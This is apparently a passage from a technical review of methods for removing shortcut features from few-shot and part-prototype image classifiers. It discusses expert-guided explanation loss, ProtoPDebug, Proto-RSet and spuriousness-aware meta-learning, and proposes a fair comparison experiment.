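Experts often know where the evidence in a picture lies, even if they can't tell what a network has learned from it. Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, used this knowledge to train a ProtoNet on medical scans. Their method compares two areas of each training query. One is the mask $M$, the region that a radiologist marked as abnormal. The other is a map $G$ from Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to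 estimate which regions support the model's answer. The explanation loss falls as the two areas overlap more:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = 1-\frac{2|G\cap M|}{|G|+|M|}, \qquad L = L_{\text{proto}}+\alpha L_{\text{exp}}.$$

If the map covers 100 pixels, the mask covers 60 and they share 40, the explanation loss is $1-80/160=0.5$. With the recommended $\alpha=0.1$, this adds 0.05 to the classification loss $L_{\text{proto}}$. Training on the sum changes the embedding network, and the finished model can classify a new scan without anyone marking regions on it.

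Wang and colleagues used brain scans from BraTS, which have detailed tumour outlines, and chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR and SIIM-COVID, which have boxes around abnormalities. Each dataset had three classes, so random guessing would score 33%.

| Dataset | Examples per class | Ordinary ProtoNet | Trained on marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | 1 | 75.23% | 79.00% |
| BraTS | 3 | 84.67% | 89.23% |
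| BraTS | 5 | 89.21% | 92.05% |
| VinDr-CXR | 1 | 42.18% | 41.75% |
| VinDr-CXR | 3 | 54.26% | 56.49% |
| VinDr-CXR | 5 | 56.21% | 76.12% |
| SIIM-COVID | 1 | 40.83% | 39.42% |
| SIIM-COVID | 3 | 44.61% | 42.95% |
| SIIM-COVID | 5 | 51.00% | 62.08% |

With five examples per class, the method helped on all three datasets, but with one or three examples it gave little or no benefit on the X-rays. These are the best results from several training lengths, and they are hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. When Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$, also with three examples per class, the method scored 73.29% on VinDr-CXR, far above the 56.49% they reported as its best 3-shot result, so the size of the gain on X-rays is uncertain. On BraTS, the gain was smaller but more consistent. Over five runs, the guided model averaged 91.6% and the ordinary one 89.2%.

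To test whether the experts' knowledge was responsible for the improvement, Wang and colleagues shuffled the Grad-CAM maps before comparing them with the masks, so that the extra loss no longer carried correct information. On BraTS, this lowered accuracy to 84.22%, five points below the ordinary model's. On VinDr-CXR, it raised accuracy from 56.21% to 60.36%, about a fifth of the gain from the correct maps. Most of the benefit depended on the right regions, but some of the benefit on X-rays came from adding almost any extra loss.

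The overlap between the maps and the masks also improved, from 0.42 to 0.61 on BraTS, where 1 is a perfect match. The training aimed to increase this overlap, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model stopped using other regions. Like other heat maps, a map centred on the tumour may still reflect a mark in the corner of the image, so the developer should also change the corner and rerun the model.

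The test episodes apparently contained the same classes as training, since each dataset had three classes and each episode used three. The results therefore show that marked regions can improve an embedding network for known diseases, but not that the improvement carries over to a disease that first appears in a support set. Guidance could even do harm if the new disease shows up in a part of the scan that the experts never marked.

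### Removing faulty prototypes

If a model stored its knowledge in pieces that a person could recognise, a developer could delete the faulty ones. Part-prototype networks are designed for this. They are ordinary image classifiers with a fixed list of classes, unlike the similarly named ProtoNets. During training, each class gets a few lasting prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training picture, such as a crow's beak. The network finds the best match for each prototype in a new picture, and its last layer adds up the weighted matches to score the classes. A shortcut may then appear as a prototype of a patch of sky.

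Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced a repair procedure called ProtoPDebug.

1. The program shows the user each prototype, together with the training pictures that match it best.
2. The user marks matches that look wrong, and optionally some that look right.
3. The program cuts out the marked patches and stores them as concepts to forget or to remember.
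4. It trains the network further, with a penalty when a class's prototypes respond to a forbidden patch and a reward when they respond to a valid one.
5. The user inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle repeats until none looks wrong.

For $v$ classes, the penalty for forbidden patches is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\ \max_{p\in P_y,\ q\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,q),$$

where $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ its forbidden patches, and $\mathrm{act}$ measures how strongly a prototype responds to a patch. Since the penalty remains in force during later training, it also discourages the network from learning the same shortcut again.

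In one test, Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares on the training pictures of three out of five bird species. After one correction per square, the repaired network did as well on clean test pictures as a network trained without the squares. An older method, which penalises prototypes for responding to pixels a person has marked as irrelevant, didn't improve on the faulty network when it had masks for three pictures, and still fell short with masks for every training picture. The corrections were more efficient than the masks because forbidding a square once applies to every picture.

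Natural backgrounds took more work to correct. On five bird species chosen because backgrounds strongly affected their classification, the average F1 score, which combines missed birds and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. For COVID-19 detection, tested on chest X-rays from other collections, it rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The network also learned new shortcuts when old ones were removed. After a user rejected tree branches for one species, it learned a prototype of a chain, and in the experiment with squares it occasionally learned to rely on water.

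*But that's not why* (Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Of 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species, about 206 on average showed no part of the bird. Moving these away from the rejected patches left between 38 and 77 prototypes on other parts of the background. Removing nearly all of them took five rounds, with about 350 simulated clicks in total, and accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.9%. Switching off the rejected prototypes and refitting the last layer gave 77.6% accuracy, but left many others that only partly covered a bird. Some loss is expected on an ordinary test set, where backgrounds still help to identify the species.

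Repeated training makes this kind of repair slow. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoided it with a tool called Proto-RSet. It keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and considers only the last-layer weights $w$. Near the best weights $w^*$, the training loss is approximately

$$\ell(w)\approx \ell(w^*)+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^\top H(w-w^*),$$

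where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. All the weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. To remove a prototype, the program looks for a point in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is none, it warns the user that the removal would cost too much accuracy.

Suppose two prototypes have $H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$ and the first has a weight of 1. Setting that weight to zero and leaving the other alone raises the loss by 0.5. If the second weight can also change, it increases by 0.9 and the loss rises by only 0.095. The second prototype can stand in for the first because they respond to similar pictures. But if the first showed water, the second may show it too, so removing the first may not help.

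Donnelly and colleagues recruited 31 people online to correct a bird classifier that had learned to use coloured squares in 100 of its 200 classes. The participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each. Donnelly and colleagues then applied each person's list of removals with other methods.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |
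| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 |
| Set the weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. The participants needed 33.6 minutes in total, so they spent nearly all their time looking at prototypes. The experiment is good evidence that people without training can make such corrections quickly. The small change in accuracy does not show how the corrected model would respond to a square on the wrong bird.

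In a model trained on photographs of skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found ten prototypes that missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The program removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It warned that it could not remove the tenth within the limit, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. A model may therefore depend heavily on a prototype that looks irrelevant to a person, either because the prototype is a strong shortcut or because the picture of it is misleading.

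None of these results comes from a few-shot model learning new classes, and such a model has no equivalent of the central step, deleting a prototype. A ProtoNet computes new prototypes for each task, so it has no lasting heron prototype to delete. Proto-RSet also relies on a large training set to determine which last-layer weights are acceptable. Five pictures per class would rule out so few weights that the method would allow almost any removal, and its warning would be of little use.

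ProtoPDebug's penalty might be easier to adapt. A developer could store cut-outs of water and penalise the embedding network whenever a prototype computed in a training episode responds to them. This would suppress the water feature in every future task, including those where water is relevant, such as sorting by habitat. None of these researchers has tested this adaptation.

### Training against detected shortcuts

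Zheng, Ye and Zhang, whose FewSTAB system tests few-shot models for shortcuts, have also proposed a way to train classifiers to rely less on shortcuts. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses meta-learning episodes to make an ordinary classifier more robust.

1. As in FewSTAB, a captioning model supplies the possible shortcuts, this time from the training pictures.
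2. For each class $y$ and attribute $a$, the program compares the classifier's accuracy on pictures of that class with and without the attribute:

$$\gamma(y,a)=\tanh\left|\log\frac{\mathrm{acc}(y\text{ with }a)}{\mathrm{acc}(y\text{ without }a)}\right|.$$

3. It builds training tasks from the pairs with high scores, giving the support and query sets different links between class and attribute.
4. It trains the classifier to do well on the query set after learning from the support set, then measures the scores again and repeats the process.

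If the classifier recognises 95% of waterbirds with water and 60% of those without it, the score is 0.43. Equal accuracies give a score of zero. A high score, like any gap measured without clean queries, doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the water.

Zheng and colleagues report that their method, which does not need the shortcuts to be specified in advance, gave the best results of those they compared on five benchmark datasets. The classes stay the same throughout, so this too is evidence about ordinary classifiers.

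The idea should transfer to few-shot models more easily than deleting prototypes does, because it changes the episodes they already train on. In the two-number ProtoNet, the margin in favour of the right class is $4+36s^2$ for a matched query and $4-36s^2$ for a mismatched one. Training only on matched queries increases $s$, so the model relies more on the background. If half the queries are mismatched, the average classification loss is lowest at $s=0$. If only 5% are mismatched, the best $s$ is about 0.2, which is still below one third, the threshold above which the model misclassifies mismatched queries.

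A real network has many more ways to reduce its loss, and it could learn to ignore only the backgrounds in its training episodes, so the developer would have to test it on new classes with new backgrounds. In some training episodes, the background should define the classes while the objects vary. The network would then have to keep both kinds of information and use the support set to determine which defines the classes, provided the support set varies enough to show this.

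### Correcting a model without understanding it

Several repairs work even when nobody knows what the embedding represents, which is a serious objection to the idea that correcting a model requires interpreting it. In the SpurAudio experiments, a different decision rule cut the loss from changed backgrounds by several points on most frozen networks. More varied training pictures can also weaken a shortcut, as the two-number example suggests. Zheng and colleagues mention earlier methods that blend training pictures, or that retrain only the last layer on data balanced between groups such as cows on grass and cows elsewhere.

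To balance the data, a developer must know that grass might be a problem, but can learn this from the pictures without examining the network's internals. Spuriousness-aware training requires even less prior knowledge, because a program proposes the attributes and measures the model's errors. Reweighting by influence uses the network's gradients, but it doesn't require knowing what any number in the embedding means.

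A new decision rule leaves information about the background in the embedding, and a rule such as Proto-LP may not help a user with a single query. The developer can't predict such failures from an improved average.

Varying the data can only stop the model from relying on the features that were varied. If pictures of waterbirds on land and on water all come from the same camera, the model may still recognise them by the camera. The developer also can't tell from higher accuracy whether the model learned to ignore the background or became better at recognising birds. If the background is no longer available to the classifier, a future task that depends on it will fail without warning.

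Much of this can be tested from outside the model, however. Matched, mismatched and clean queries can show whether the model relies less on a named attribute, and tasks defined by that attribute can show whether the model has lost it. Looking inside the model has a clear advantage only if it reveals a fault that nobody thought to test for, or suggests a repair that outside tests would not. Part-prototype networks do this for visible faults such as squares and branches. Adebayo and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on current explanations for faint or unfamiliar faults.

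The evidence so far therefore suggests that a developer needs to know enough about a fault to detect it and to check that it has gone, but often doesn't need to know how the network represents it.

### A comparison at equal labelling effort

To find out whether understanding the representation improves the repair, researchers would have to give each approach the same amount of human work. Existing comparisons only come close to this. Bontempelli and colleagues compared three corrections with three pixel masks, but did not consider the time needed to collect more varied pictures. Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing 680 training scans for BraTS. Random selection gave 58.01% accuracy, choosing scans the model was uncertain about gave 72.25%, and also considering whether the model's map missed the marked region gave 76.85%. The last method needs a radiologist's mask for every candidate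 scan, so the count of 680 leaves out most of the work. It suits collections that experts have already marked.

A fairer experiment could go as follows.

1. Train several copies of a few-shot model on tasks with two planted shortcuts. Tell the participants about one, such as the background, and keep the other secret, such as a faint scanner mark.
2. Give each participant ten hours. If labelling a picture takes 10 seconds and labelling it with a marked region takes a minute, this buys 3,600 labels or 600 marked pictures. Time spent studying explanations counts too.
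3. Assign participants at random to one of five approaches: labelling random extra pictures, labelling pictures chosen for their variety, marking relevant regions, inspecting explanations and rejecting faulty features, or reweighting training tasks by influence.
4. Test each approach with both the original decision rule and a better one, since changing the rule takes no labelling.
5. Let participants choose their settings on one set of tasks, and measure the results on another with new classes and new backgrounds.
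6. Record matched and mismatched accuracy for both shortcuts, and accuracy on tasks in which the background is the right feature to use.

Each approach would need several participants and several trained copies. If results vary between copies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of five copies each has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A gain of 2 points would then be detectable, ignoring differences between participants.

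If varied pictures or a better decision rule worked as well as inspection on both shortcuts, the extra effort of understanding the representation would be hard to justify for this purpose. If inspection did better only on the secret shortcut, its value would be in finding faults, which developers could then repair by whatever method was easiest. If inspection also did clearly better on the known shortcut, that would be the best evidence that understanding the representation improves the correction itself.
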